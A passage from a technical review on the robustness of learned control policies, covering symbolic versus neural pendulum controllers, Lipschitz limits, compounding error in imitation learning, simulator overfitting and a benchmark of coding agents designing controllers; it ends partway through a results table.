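The motor contributes at most 6 to the pendulum's angular acceleration and gravity up to 15, so the motor cannot lift the pendulum directly and has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. The penalty at each step is θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001a², and the return is minus the total penalty over 200 steps of 0.05 seconds. The other plant is a cart that swings up a pole and balances it, and the reward is cos θ at each of 500 steps.

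For each plant they trained a deep network by reinforcement learning. They then fitted a small network (10 neurons for the pendulum, 25 for the cart-pole) and several short formulas to its actions. Formulas appeal to engineers because a person can read them. Fitting alone gave a formula with a mean return of −1,061 on the pendulum, so they tuned the constants further to raise the return. They also tested a formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published in 2021:

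a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27

Cyranka and colleagues perturbed the pendulum simulator by switching it from semi-implicit Euler to explicit Euler. The semi-implicit scheme, used in training, first updates the speed and then uses the new speed to update the angle. The explicit scheme uses the old speed instead. Rearranging the equations shows that the explicit scheme is equivalent to the semi-implicit one with an angle that is one step old, both in the gravity term and in the controller's input. The change therefore acts like a delay of 0.05 seconds. The researchers also halved the time step, which brings either scheme closer to the true pendulum.

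The table gives mean returns over 100 episodes. Episodes with the halved step have twice as many steps, so their returns are divided by two here.

| Pendulum controller | Training simulator | Explicit | Half step, semi-implicit | Half step, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −159 | −497 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −216 | −455 |
| Formula tuned by evolution | −165 | −659 | −166 | −510 |
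| 10-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −156 | −145 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −149 | −139 |

In the training simulator, the published formula and the deep network score almost the same, with returns of −150 and −149. Under the explicit scheme, the formula's return falls to −703, while the deep network's rises to −138. Halving the time step lowers the formula's raw return to −318 and the deep network's to −298. Cyranka and colleagues describe the halved step as harmful to the formula, but the deep network's return falls almost as much, so nearly all of the formula's drop comes from counting more steps.

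The cart-pole results have the same order but smaller gaps. The controllers were trained in the explicit simulator, and switching to the semi-implicit one lowered the mean return from 334 to 220 for a formula, from 333 to 273 for the 25-neuron network, and from 383 to 381 for the deep network.

### Trajectories that never reach the target

Mean return can hide rare failures, so Cyranka and colleagues searched for the starting states with the lowest returns. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries a batch of candidates and draws the next batch around the worst-performing ones. On the pendulum, with runs of 1,000 steps in the training simulator, the worst return was −426 for the deep network, −874 for the published formula, −927 for the 10-neuron network and −9,870 for a formula with nine operations. The return barely changes once a controller has balanced the pendulum, so these worst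 cases can be compared with average returns. Even the deep network's worst return was nearly three times as negative as its average.

A return of −9,870 is −1,000π², which is what a pendulum gets if it hangs motionless for all 1,000 steps. In that position sin θ and ω are both zero, so the formula outputs zero, as the continuous network does opposite the target on the circle. This trajectory is unstable because the formula amplifies any swing near the hanging position, so the slightest push would dislodge the pendulum. Cyranka and colleagues, however, describe the trajectories their search finds as necessarily stable.

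A less extreme result is more worrying. For the formula a = −6.65 sin θ − 2.73ω cos θ, the search found starting states near θ = 2.73 with returns of about −7,480, again in the training simulator. At this angle, 24 degrees from hanging, sin θ is 0.4 and gravity contributes 6 to the plant's equation, equal to the most the motor can contribute. The formula outputs a torque of −2.66, which is limited to −2, so the motor pushes straight toward upright at full power. The pendulum does not rise, because it would have to swing back first. As long as the motor stays at its limit, small swings around this point neither grow nor die out, so a small disturbance does not free the pendulum.

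By the same equation, these trapped states make up about 0.65 percent of the benchmark's usual starting states. A test of 100 random episodes would miss them about half the time. If one episode started in one, its return of roughly −1,490 would lower the mean by only about 13, which is easy to overlook when ordinary returns have a standard deviation of around 90.

Another weakness of the cart-pole's return is that it counts only the pole's angle. One formula held the pole within about 0.01 radians of upright while the cart accelerated away. To detect such cases, the search added the squared speeds of the cart and pole to the cost and ignored the rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves its track. Under the semi-implicit scheme, the worst cost in 2,000 steps was about 41,000 for the formula and 2.7 million for the 25-neuron network. The deep network had no such runaway at the original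 time step, but its worst cost was 396,000 when the step was halved. A normal episode would have ended long before costs grew this large, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that all three controllers can let the cart run away.

A trajectory that seems to go on forever might be an artifact of rounding, so Cyranka and colleagues proved that some of the orbits exist. An orbit that repeats after m steps solves a system of equations in which each state follows from the one before and the first follows from the last. They took an approximate solution from simulation and defined a correction step similar to Newton's method. They then used interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed bounds on every rounding error, to check that this step brings any two points in a small region around the approximate solution closer together. Such a step leaves exactly one point in the region unchanged,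 and that point is the true orbit.

For the published formula under the explicit scheme, they proved that there is an orbit in which the pendulum makes a full turn every 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds, and never stops. With finer time steps, they found such orbits under both schemes. At a step of 0.001 seconds, the periods under the two schemes are 1.84 and 1.87 seconds, which suggests that the orbit is a property of the pendulum itself and that the coarse training simulator had hidden it. The gradient-tuned formula has such orbits even in the training simulator.

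They also proved that periodic orbits exist for the deep cart-pole network, to their knowledge the first such proof for a deep network controller. In these orbits the pole wobbles harmlessly, staying within 3.5 degrees of upright. They could not rigorously bound the cost of the deep network's bad trajectories, because the error bounds grew too wide over many steps of such a large network.

### Does robustness rise with parameter count?

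Cyranka and colleagues conjecture that a controller's robustness is proportional to its parametric complexity, though they state the opposite in one sentence of their introduction, apparently by mistake. Their mean returns fit the conjecture. Their worst cases fit it less well, because the 25-neuron network lost the cart far more violently than the formula did. The controllers also differed in more than size. The deep network learned from reward, while the small networks and all the formulas except the published one began as copies of the deep network. A formula built from a few algebraic operations also has a different mathematical form from a network.

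In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), widening a network's layers from 64 to 256 units raised the return by roughly 100 to 250 percent when the length of a pole changed, and by 40 to 120 percent when the actions were perturbed. But this network only helps the training algorithm prepare for the worst case and is not the controller. *SINDy-RL* (2024) replaced trained networks with formulas and got mixed results. On a pendulum-like swing-up task, a formula with 55 coefficients gave smoother control than a 4,674-parameter network that had overfitted. On a simulated cylinder in a flow, the formula reduced drag by only 3.7 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for the network.

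The most direct test goes against the conjecture. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary method to train networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units each, and scored them by their worst return instead of their mean return. A network passed if, with 99 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of noisy simulated runs broke a safety limit or fell below a stated return. On the cart-pole, every size passed, and size made little difference to the worst return. On a quadrotor drone, networks with 2 units per layer failed at both control rates tested, and those with 4 units per layer failed at the slower rate. Among the networks that passed, larger ones tended to have smaller verified safe regions, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of searching over more parameters.

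The training method mattered more than size. With standard reinforcement learning, one network across the same five sizes passed on the cart-pole and none passed on the drone. But the largest of these networks has about 1,600 parameters, compared with more than 120,000 in Cyranka's deep cart-pole network, so the test covers only the lower end of the range of network sizes.

A controller's structure can also matter more than its size. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) made a four-legged robot walk using simple oscillators with fewer than 25 parameters. In simulation, the oscillators reached 0.55 meters per second and a deep reinforcement learning controller reached 0.81. On the real robot, with no randomization in training, the oscillators reached 0.36 and the reinforcement learning controller reached 0.04. Because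 the oscillators use no sensor readings, sensor noise cannot affect them, but they also cannot react to a push, and pushes reduced their performance.

These results do not support a general rule that more parameters make a controller more robust. A controller needs enough parameters to represent a working control law, and the drone needed more than the cart-pole. The evidence that adding parameters beyond that point helps comes mainly from one study of two small plants.

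### Smoothness against fit

Engineers often limit a network's Lipschitz constant to keep it smooth and less sensitive to noise, but the limit also restricts which control laws the network can fit. In the running example, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), a network with a limit below 0.1 cannot stabilize the plant. A low limit above 0.1 makes the controller react less to a single bad reading, but a lasting sensor error then pushes the state further off. With u = −kx and a constant sensor error e, the state settles at −ke/(k − 0.1), which in magnitude is 1.2 times the error for k = 0.6 and three times the error for k = 0.15.

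In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) measured the effect of limiting a network's Lipschitz constant on a pendulum swing-up task, where the best control law has sharp jumps. A limit of 4 lowered the return only slightly, from −153 for an unrestricted network to −157. The limited network kept the pendulum upright despite a delay of 0.1 seconds or a small adversarial sensor error, but the unrestricted one did not. A limit of 3 was strict enough to harm performance.

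Some ways of enforcing the limit make the network smoother than the designer intended. Spectral normalization, a common method, limits each layer separately, and the product of these limits can far exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant. On the video game Pong, Barbara and colleagues found that spectrally normalized networks never learned to win with a limit of 20 or less, while a less conservative construction worked well with a limit of 10.

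A single limit on steepness may also not suit every state, since a good control law may be steep in some states and flat in others. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that a global limit can keep training from reaching the optimal controller. A method in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) instead penalizes steepness between each state and nearby states, roughly as far away as the system moves in one step.

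Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, measured the trade-off on a real drone. Near the ground, the air from its rotors pushes back and disturbs the landing. A network predicts this disturbance, an observer corrects the prediction by comparing expected with measured motion, and a conventional controller uses the corrected prediction to cancel the disturbance. According to their stability proof, the feedback through the network grows in proportion to its Lipschitz constant, so the rest of the loop has to do less to keep the drone stable when the network is smoother.

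They trained the network on landings over flat ground and tested it both there and beside a slope, which changes the airflow. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the remaining height error, in centimeters. The main comparisons used five landings each.

| Lipschitz limit | Flat ground | Beside a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 ± 2.42 | 1.69 ± 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
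| 1.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 1.53 ± 2.07 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 ± 2.11 | 2.59 ± 2.49 |
| Observer without network | 1.84 ± 1.89 | 0.66 ± 0.10 |

With a limit of 0.2, the network underfits, and the drone lands less accurately on flat ground than it does with no network. A limit of 1.0 is best on flat ground. Beside the slope, 0.5 is best, though it hardly improves on the observer alone. Zhang and colleagues chose 1.0, prioritizing accuracy under familiar conditions. These limits do not carry over to other controllers, because they depend on how the network's inputs and outputs are scaled.

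The means are also less informative than they look because there were so few landings. Beside the slope, the errors with the limit of 1.0 had a standard deviation larger than their mean. Four landings with an error of 0.6 centimeters and one with 5.2 would produce almost exactly these figures. If so, the network with the looser limit usually landed as well as the smoother one and failed badly once.

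## Imitation errors that grow over time

Behavior cloning treats the expert's recorded states and actions as separate examples. But when the trained network controls the plant, its own actions affect which states come next. A slightly wrong action leads to a state slightly off the expert's path. The training data contain few examples of such states, so the network's output there depends on how it extrapolates. The next action may be worse and carry the plant further from the path, a process engineers call compounding error.

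*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this problem in the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning algorithm, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller trained to imitate it often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had never been in that position. More demonstrations did not help, since the expert was never in that position in those either.

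### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon T, the number of steps in a run. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε each time. In the worst case, every later step then costs 1, which adds at most T. The expected total cost J therefore satisfies

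J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With ε = 0.0001, the extra cost is at most 1 over 100 steps and at most 100 over 1,000 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost over 1,000 steps would be at most 0.1. The bound is tight because the extra cost does grow quadratically on some tasks.

The bound assumes that the clone can match the expert's action exactly most of the time. This is reasonable for discrete actions, such as button presses, but not for continuous ones, such as valve positions. In the running example, the controller u = −0.57x is within 5 percent of the expert's −0.6x, but the two match exactly only at x = 0. So ε is 1 and the bound is T², which is useless because the total cost cannot exceed T.

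Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this problem is general. A learner given exact samples of a smooth function can approximate it ever more closely and still have no guarantee of matching it exactly at a new point. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) rounds the actions to a finite set, which makes exact matches possible again. But rounding adds another error, and the results of Simchowitz and colleagues imply that this error can also compound.

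### Two plants with identical demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the plant is stable. They assume a strong form of stability, both for the plant alone and for the plant under the expert's control: if two copies start in different states or receive different actions, the effect of the difference fades exponentially.

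The core of their proof is a pair of linear plants with two state variables, p and q, and two actions, u and v. One choice of their free parameter gives these numbers:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.4p + 0.6q + u | −0.9p + 0.6q + u |
| Next q | −0.6p + 0.2q + v | 0.2q + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4p − 0.6q | 0.9p − 0.6q |
| Expert's v | 0.6p | 0 |

Both plants settle without any control. In plant A, p would grow by 40 percent a step on its own, but a positive p lowers q, which then brings p back down. Each expert brings p to zero in one step and shrinks q by 80 percent.

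Now suppose p is zero in every demonstration. In both plants the expert chooses u = −0.6q and v = 0, and p stays at zero while q shrinks. The recordings are identical, so the learner cannot tell which plant it has. The data determine how to respond to q but not to p.

Near the target, a smooth imitator that matches the data has the form u = ap − 0.6q for some number a. The term −0.6q cancels the effect of q on p, including the part that kept plant A stable. Each step therefore multiplies p by 1.4 + a in plant A and by −0.9 + a in plant B. Plant A is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and plant B only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilizes both. With the best compromise, a = −0.25, deviations in p grow by 15 percent a step in either plant, so an error of 0.001 reaches 1 after about 50 steps.

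For this to happen, something must first move p away from zero. The full construction therefore adds a separate region of starting states, where the expert's action is a curved function that a network can learn only approximately. The expert goes straight from there to zero. The imitator misses slightly, leaving an error in p that no demonstration shows how to correct.

By the theorem, even if a learner can reduce the error on the expert's states to about ε, a smooth, deterministic imitator can still do worse than the expert over T steps by an amount proportional to 1.05ᵀε, up to a ceiling. 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The ceiling is lower for imitators that are allowed to be steeper or more sharply curved. Adding random noise to the actions does not help if the noise has the same distribution in every state.

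The argument depends on the learner not knowing the plant's dynamics. A learner that knew it had plant A could limit its search to values of a that stabilize plant A. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this would avoid compounding error, although the search might take too much computation. Without that knowledge, a better training algorithm does not help, because the theorem covers every smooth, deterministic controller that a learner could derive from the demonstrations. A uniform error bound around the path, like those used for copied MPC, would also prevent compounding error, but demonstrations with p = 0 cannot establish one.

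### When doing nothing works better

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several controllers on a nonlinear version of this construction and measured the largest deviation along p, which the expert keeps at zero. Taking no action or random actions gave larger errors than the clone at first, but those errors stopped growing because the plant is stable. The clone's error kept growing and eventually became larger. The clone's deviation also rose during training even as its error on held-out expert data fell, so using that error to decide when to stop training would have meant keeping a worse controller.

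The experiment uses a plant designed to be difficult, so it does not show how often real plants behave this way. A controller that does nothing does not perform the expert's task.

Diffusion policies did better than the ordinary clone. A diffusion policy is a network that starts from random numbers and refines them into an action over several passes, so its actions can vary randomly in a way that depends on the state. This randomness can help, for example, when the system is x(t+1) = ±1.1x(t) + u(t) and the learner does not know the sign. Any smooth, deterministic controller fails for one of the signs. A controller could instead choose 1.1x or −1.1x at each step by tossing a coin. A correct guess sends the state to zero, where it stays, and a wrong guess multiplies its size by 2.2. Starting from 0.001, the state passes 1 only after nine wrong guesses in a row, which has a probability of 1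 in 512.

In the rare bad runs, though, x becomes very large, and its average size still grows by 10 percent a step. This strategy would suit a task where a failed run does limited harm, but not a machine that a large deviation would destroy. The example also does not show that trained diffusion policies use such a strategy, and Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

### Executing several actions at a time

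In the same experiment, the diffusion policy improved further when it planned four or eight actions at once and carried them out without observing the state in between. Most recent robot controllers trained by imitation use this technique, called action chunking.

Executing actions in chunks can limit error growth when the plant is stable on its own. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t) and the clone applies u = 0.5x, which would suit a plant with a factor of −0.8 but here makes x grow by 30 percent a step. If the clone instead plans two actions at a time using the incorrect factor of −0.8, it predicts that the state will go from x to −0.3x, so it plans 0.5x followed by −0.15x. After both actions the real state is 0.89x, and after a chunk of four actions it is 0.59x. The clone's model is still wrong, but the clone reacts to its own errors less often, so the plant's stability has time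 to reduce them.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the plant is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the error over a whole run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the run is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the plant's stability constants. The theorem also assumes that the learned controller would stabilize some model of the plant, which need not be accurate.

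The experiments fit the theory. On a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool, executing longer chunks raised the success rate much more than only predicting them. The arm has a low-level position controller, which makes the system the network controls stable. The running robot HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking severely hurt performance on it.

Robot tasks may not have the stability that the theorem assumes. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action in simulated manipulation tasks and followed its effect. When the robot continued its planned actions, the effect clearly shrank over 24 steps in at most 5.5 percent of states in each of the twelve tasks. In most states it neither doubled nor halved. Over the first eight steps, it at least doubled in 40 to 85 percent of states, depending on the task, and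 then usually leveled off. Replanning at every step rarely turned growth into shrinkage. Chunking may therefore work in these tasks because errors stop growing, even though they do not fade as the theorem requires.

Chunking can also help for reasons unrelated to stability. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who pauses while grasping a drawer handle. A clone that sees only the current state has no information about how long the pause has lasted, but a chunk can include the whole pause. This effect cannot explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, because their expert was a deterministic network that responded only to the current state.

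Lazzati and colleagues also tested delayed controllers, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation several steps old. The table gives success rates in percent for three of their simulated benchmarks. In the last column, a network trained to produce chunks chooses one action at a time from observations of randomly varying age.

| Benchmark | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
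|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Picking up a can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Hanging up a tool | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90 a fixed delay works better than chunks, so committing to several actions is not essential there. Lazzati and colleagues explain that an older observation comes from a state with less accumulated error, which is closer to the training data. On the tool task a fixed delay recovers only half the gain from chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the rest to averaging, because a network trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many earlier observations.

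In their theory, the worst-case error over T steps grows by a factor of (k+1)^(T/k) for both chunks of k actions and delays of k steps, compared with 2ᵀ for a clone that uses the current state. For 100 steps and k = 10, that is about 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰, which is still far too large to serve as a guarantee. The theory also assumes that the plant never magnifies a difference between two states. The plant in the running example magnifies differences by a factor of 1.1 per step, and a two-step delay makes even the exact expert controller unstable there.

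### Why unstable plants need different data

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the plant may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid exponential error in the worst case. The error can grow like 2ᵀ until it reaches the maximum cost, even if the controller is randomized, uses past states or changes its output abruptly. The expert stabilizes every plant in their construction, but the learner cannot tell from the recordings which plant it has. Doing nothing is no longer safe, and neither is a long chunk of actions, because errors grow while the controller isn't correcting them.

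The theorem requires a plant with many state variables, about 43 for a run of 100 steps. With a single variable and an unknown sign, a controller can infer the sign from the effect of its first action and correct its mistake. With many variables, there are presumably too many possibilities to test before the error has grown. The result is also a worst case over a family of plants, so it does not mean that cloning fails on every unstable plant.

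The remaining options are to know more about the plant or to collect different data. Ordinary cloning works even on an unstable plant if the expert's loop is stable, the controllers are smooth, the training error is small enough and the expert's states are spread out in every direction. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most proportional to T times the training error, plus a small term for rare states. In the two-plant example, a single demonstration with p = 0.1 and q = 0 would distinguish the plants, since the expert chooses u = −0.14 in plant A and 0.09 in plant B. A good expert rarely provides such data, because it removes deviations before they become large.

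### Asking the expert for corrections

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects training data in the states the clone reaches. The engineer first lets an ordinary clone run the plant. The expert then labels every visited state with the action it would have taken there. The engineer adds these pairs to the old data, trains a new network and repeats the process.

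One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A linear controller steered the kart using the screen image, and each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. When the controller was trained only on laps driven by the expert, more data did not reduce the number of falls. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

The guarantee bounds the extra cost by uTε plus a constant, instead of T²ε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward, and ε is the error that the best available controller makes across all the states visited during training. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. But u can be as large as T when a mistake is irreversible, which makes the bound quadratic again. ε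 also stays large if the network is too small to copy the expert in all these states.

This bound, like the earlier one, counts exact matches, but online training can also help when actions are continuous. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that, in a plasma model, training on the learner's own trajectories reduces error growth from exponential to polynomial.

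DAgger requires half-trained controllers to run the plant, which may be dangerous outside a simulator, and requires the expert to label states without controlling the plant. An MPC expert can do this by solving its optimization for each recorded state, but a human operator may find it hard to say what the right steering angle would have been.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues avoid repeated rounds by adding random noise to each of the expert's actions during data collection. They apply the noisy action to the plant but record the action without the noise. The noise pushes the plant off its usual path, and the recordings show how the expert brings it back. A clone's mistakes also enter the plant through its actions, so the noise produces the most data in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest.

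They prove that the squared error over a run is then at most proportional to T times the squared training error, even for an unstable plant. The proof requires the expert's loop to be stable and the plant, expert and clone to be smooth. The proof also uses an equal mixture of noisy and undisturbed runs, because noise shifts the path of a nonlinear plant, and a clone trained only on noisy runs may not learn the undisturbed path accurately.

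On HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger, although Zhang and colleagues collected all the data before training any network. Recording the noisy actions instead of the expert's intended ones was catastrophic at a high noise level. More noise improved performance up to a point. Once there were enough noisy runs, the share of undisturbed runs mattered little. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than noise injection because its early controllers produced poor trajectories to learn from.

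The expert and the machine must withstand the noise, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may be undesirable for very delicate manipulation. Their smoothness assumption also excludes MPC experts with discontinuous control laws.

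## Overfitting to the simulator

Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller's weights to raise its return in the simulator, so the controller can learn to rely on any simulator feature that helps. It overfits when it relies on features that the real plant lacks.

Suppose the simulator in the running example has no delay, and the cost is the sum of squared deviations after a push moves x from 0 to 1. The best controller, u = −1.1x, cancels the deviation in one step and has a cost of 1, compared with 1.33 for u = −0.6x. If the real loop uses a measurement one step old, however, the deviation oscillates and grows by about 5 percent a step under u = −1.1x, but still settles under u = −0.6x. Training in this simulator selects the controller that fails in the real loop, because a high gain has no drawback in the simulator.

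### Exploiting what the simulator leaves out

In 2010 Koos and colleagues suggested that the best solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena the simulator models poorly, according to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021). For example, in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a soft robotic fish in a simulator that calculates thrust from the tail's speed at each instant and ignores the wake. Tail speed depends on amplitude times frequency, so a large, slow stroke and a small, fast flutter can produce the same simulated thrust. A network with direct control of the motor learned the flutter.

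They had fitted the simulator to recorded tail motions that had 92 percent of their power (measured on tail speed) below 4 hertz, while the flutter had 44 percent of its power in that range. Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the controller reduced the amplitude and raised the frequency. They therefore had the network set the parameters of a smooth, rhythmic stroke with a capped frequency, which raised the share of power below 4 hertz to 97 percent in simulation. In a real pool, the capped controller came within 5 centimeters of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed runs, even though the simulated motor was far stiffer than the real one and had no delay. They never ran the flutter on the real fish, so it is unknown whether it would have failed.

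A more accurate simulator can produce a worse controller. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied a neural network that predicts a four-legged robot's next state and can therefore serve as a simulator. Controllers trained in the published version could walk in a separate physics model (the study used no real robot). Singh then trained 18 copies of the network further on data from that physics model. All 18 predicted motion in the physics model better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced controllers that failed there. A likely reason is that prediction error is averaged over recorded motions, while reinforcement learning moves the controller toward states where the errors happen to raise its return.

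### Why the best score is partly luck

Engineers usually train several controllers with different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run) and keep the one with the best score. Suppose ten controllers all have a true mean return of 100, and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen controller scores about 107.7, or 7.7 points above its true mean. With 100 controllers, the average excess is 12.5 points.

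If the controllers differ in true quality, the winner is better than average but still overrated. With a standard deviation of 5 for both true quality and noise, the top controller out of ten scores about 10.9 points above the group's average, and half of that lead is luck. Scoring each controller on 25 times as many episodes would cut the noise to 1. Scoring only the winner again on new episodes takes fewer episodes and gives an unbiased estimate of its quality. But if the new episodes run in the same simulator, they will not show whether the controller exploits the simulator's errors.

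Training can itself select from a vast number of possible controllers. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a controller optimized on n randomly drawn versions of a simulator. They show that the best score on those n versions is, on average, at least as high as the best true mean score over all versions. They call the difference the simulation optimization bias, and it shrinks as n grows.

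In one example, a catapult is on either Mars or Venus, and its spring must be set for the lowest shot without knowing which planet it is on. With 30 random draws of the planet, the best score averages about 0.9 meters better than any setting can really achieve. The theorem assumes that the real plant comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If every simulator lacks the same piece of physics, the overestimate can be larger.

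### Early tests for overfitting

Around 2017, researchers commonly judged reinforcement learning algorithms by their return in the training environment. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) found that the standard walking benchmarks started every episode from nearly the same state. The resulting controllers walked well but fell after small perturbations. Simple linear controllers got similar scores and were just as brittle, so the neural networks were not the cause. Training from more varied starting states made the controllers more robust to pushes.

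In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained networks on one set of seeds and tested them on another. In a simulated task of throwing a ball into a box, five training seeds were enough to avoid overfitting, but with five boxes to choose from, even 100 were too few. With a single training seed, the networks could also learn randomly scrambled rewards, which means they were memorizing. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared more algorithms and found them generally vulnerable to overfitting.

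### A pendulum controller trained on two models

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) tested how the model used in training affects a controller on real hardware. A motor drives a cart along a track to balance a pendulum. Their fuller model includes friction, the motor's inertia and the pendulum's nonlinear motion. The simplified model omits friction and some of the inertia. It is also linear, so it is accurate only when the pendulum is near upright.

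They trained one network on each model, using the same architecture, reward and algorithm. Each network earned a point for every hundredth of a second that the cart stayed within 0.2 meters of the center and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright. Both networks learned to balance the pendulum in simulation. The network trained on the linear model also balanced it in simulation on the fuller model, although the cart went slightly past its 0.2-meter limit.

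Each controller had five runs on the real machine. The linear-model controller failed in three, even though nobody disturbed the pendulum. In one run the pendulum fell within 5 seconds, in another the cart left the track after about 4 seconds, and in the third the cart drifted away after almost 30 seconds. In the other two runs, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds while the cart shook constantly. The fuller-model controller stabilized the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees, more than the 11.5 degrees (0.2 radians) at which its training episodes ended. It recovered more slowly from clockwise taps than from counterclockwise ones, although the plant is symmetric.

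To explain the difference, Xu and Tran calculated how much a small change in each of 12 physical parameters alters the closed loop's motion. They ranked the parameters for each controller, with 1 as the most influential.

| Parameter | Linear-model controller | Fuller-model controller |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 | 2 |
| Motor's voltage constant | 2 | 5 |
| Friction on the cart | 5 | 9 |
| Length of the pendulum | 6 | 1 |
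| Friction at the hinge | 12 | 11 |

They suggest cart friction, which the linear model omits, may be a main reason for the failures. A small error in the motor's voltage constant could also have contributed. But the linear-model controller had balanced the pendulum in the fuller simulation, which includes cart friction, so the omission alone does not explain why the pendulum fell on the real machine. The friction value could be wrong, or the machine could have delays and noise that neither model includes. Ranks also do not show how large each effect is.

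Xu and Tran then simulated both controllers from 80,979 starting states. On the fuller model, the fuller-model controller succeeded from 57 percent of them and the linear-model controller from 20 percent. Even on the linear model, the linear-model controller succeeded from only 33 percent. These figures are useful for comparison but do not measure the whole region of attraction, because the sampling concentrated around states from which a controller had already succeeded. Some of the difference may also come from luck in training, since there was only one trained network per model.

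### ControlHarbor

*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 44 tasks on 13 simulated plants, including pendulums, a robot arm with an unknown payload, a lunar lander, a crowd leaving through a narrow exit and a platoon of 20 vehicles with delayed, noisy sensors. The three hardest plants are a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid robot. Their robustness tests make the torso 20 percent heavier, lower friction by 30 percent, weaken the motors by 20 percent or raise gravity by 10 percent. Further tests push the humanoid or add sensor noise and a one-step delay in its commands. To pass a task, a controller must meet the requirement on at least 90 percent of 40 held-out seeds, on the nominal plant and under each perturbation separately.

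The reference controllers trained by reinforcement learning without these perturbations did well on the nominal plants, where the hopper traveled 20 meters. But the hopper stayed upright in only 62% of runs with the heavier torso, 0% with lower friction and 0% with weaker motors, though it did so in 100% with stronger gravity. The walker fell when its motors were weaker. The humanoid's success rate was 62.5% with weaker motors, 60% under pushes of 100 newtons and 5% with noise and delay.

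Wei and colleagues mainly studied whether AI coding agents can design controllers. They gave three Claude models an hour per session to write a controller as a short program, without neural networks or gradient-based learning. Some tasks on the legged robots required only speed and at least 90 percent of the reference controller's return. In the main version of these tasks, agents succeeded in one of nine sessions on the hopper and three of nine each on the walker and the humanoid.

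Wei and colleagues then tested the successful programs under the perturbations, on 16 seeds each. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot stayed upright and moved forward. SIMBICON is a walking method from 2007 that moves through a few target poses and adjusts the legs to keep balance.

| Program | Return | Nominal | Heavier torso | Lower friction | Weaker motors | Stronger gravity | 75 N push |
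|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
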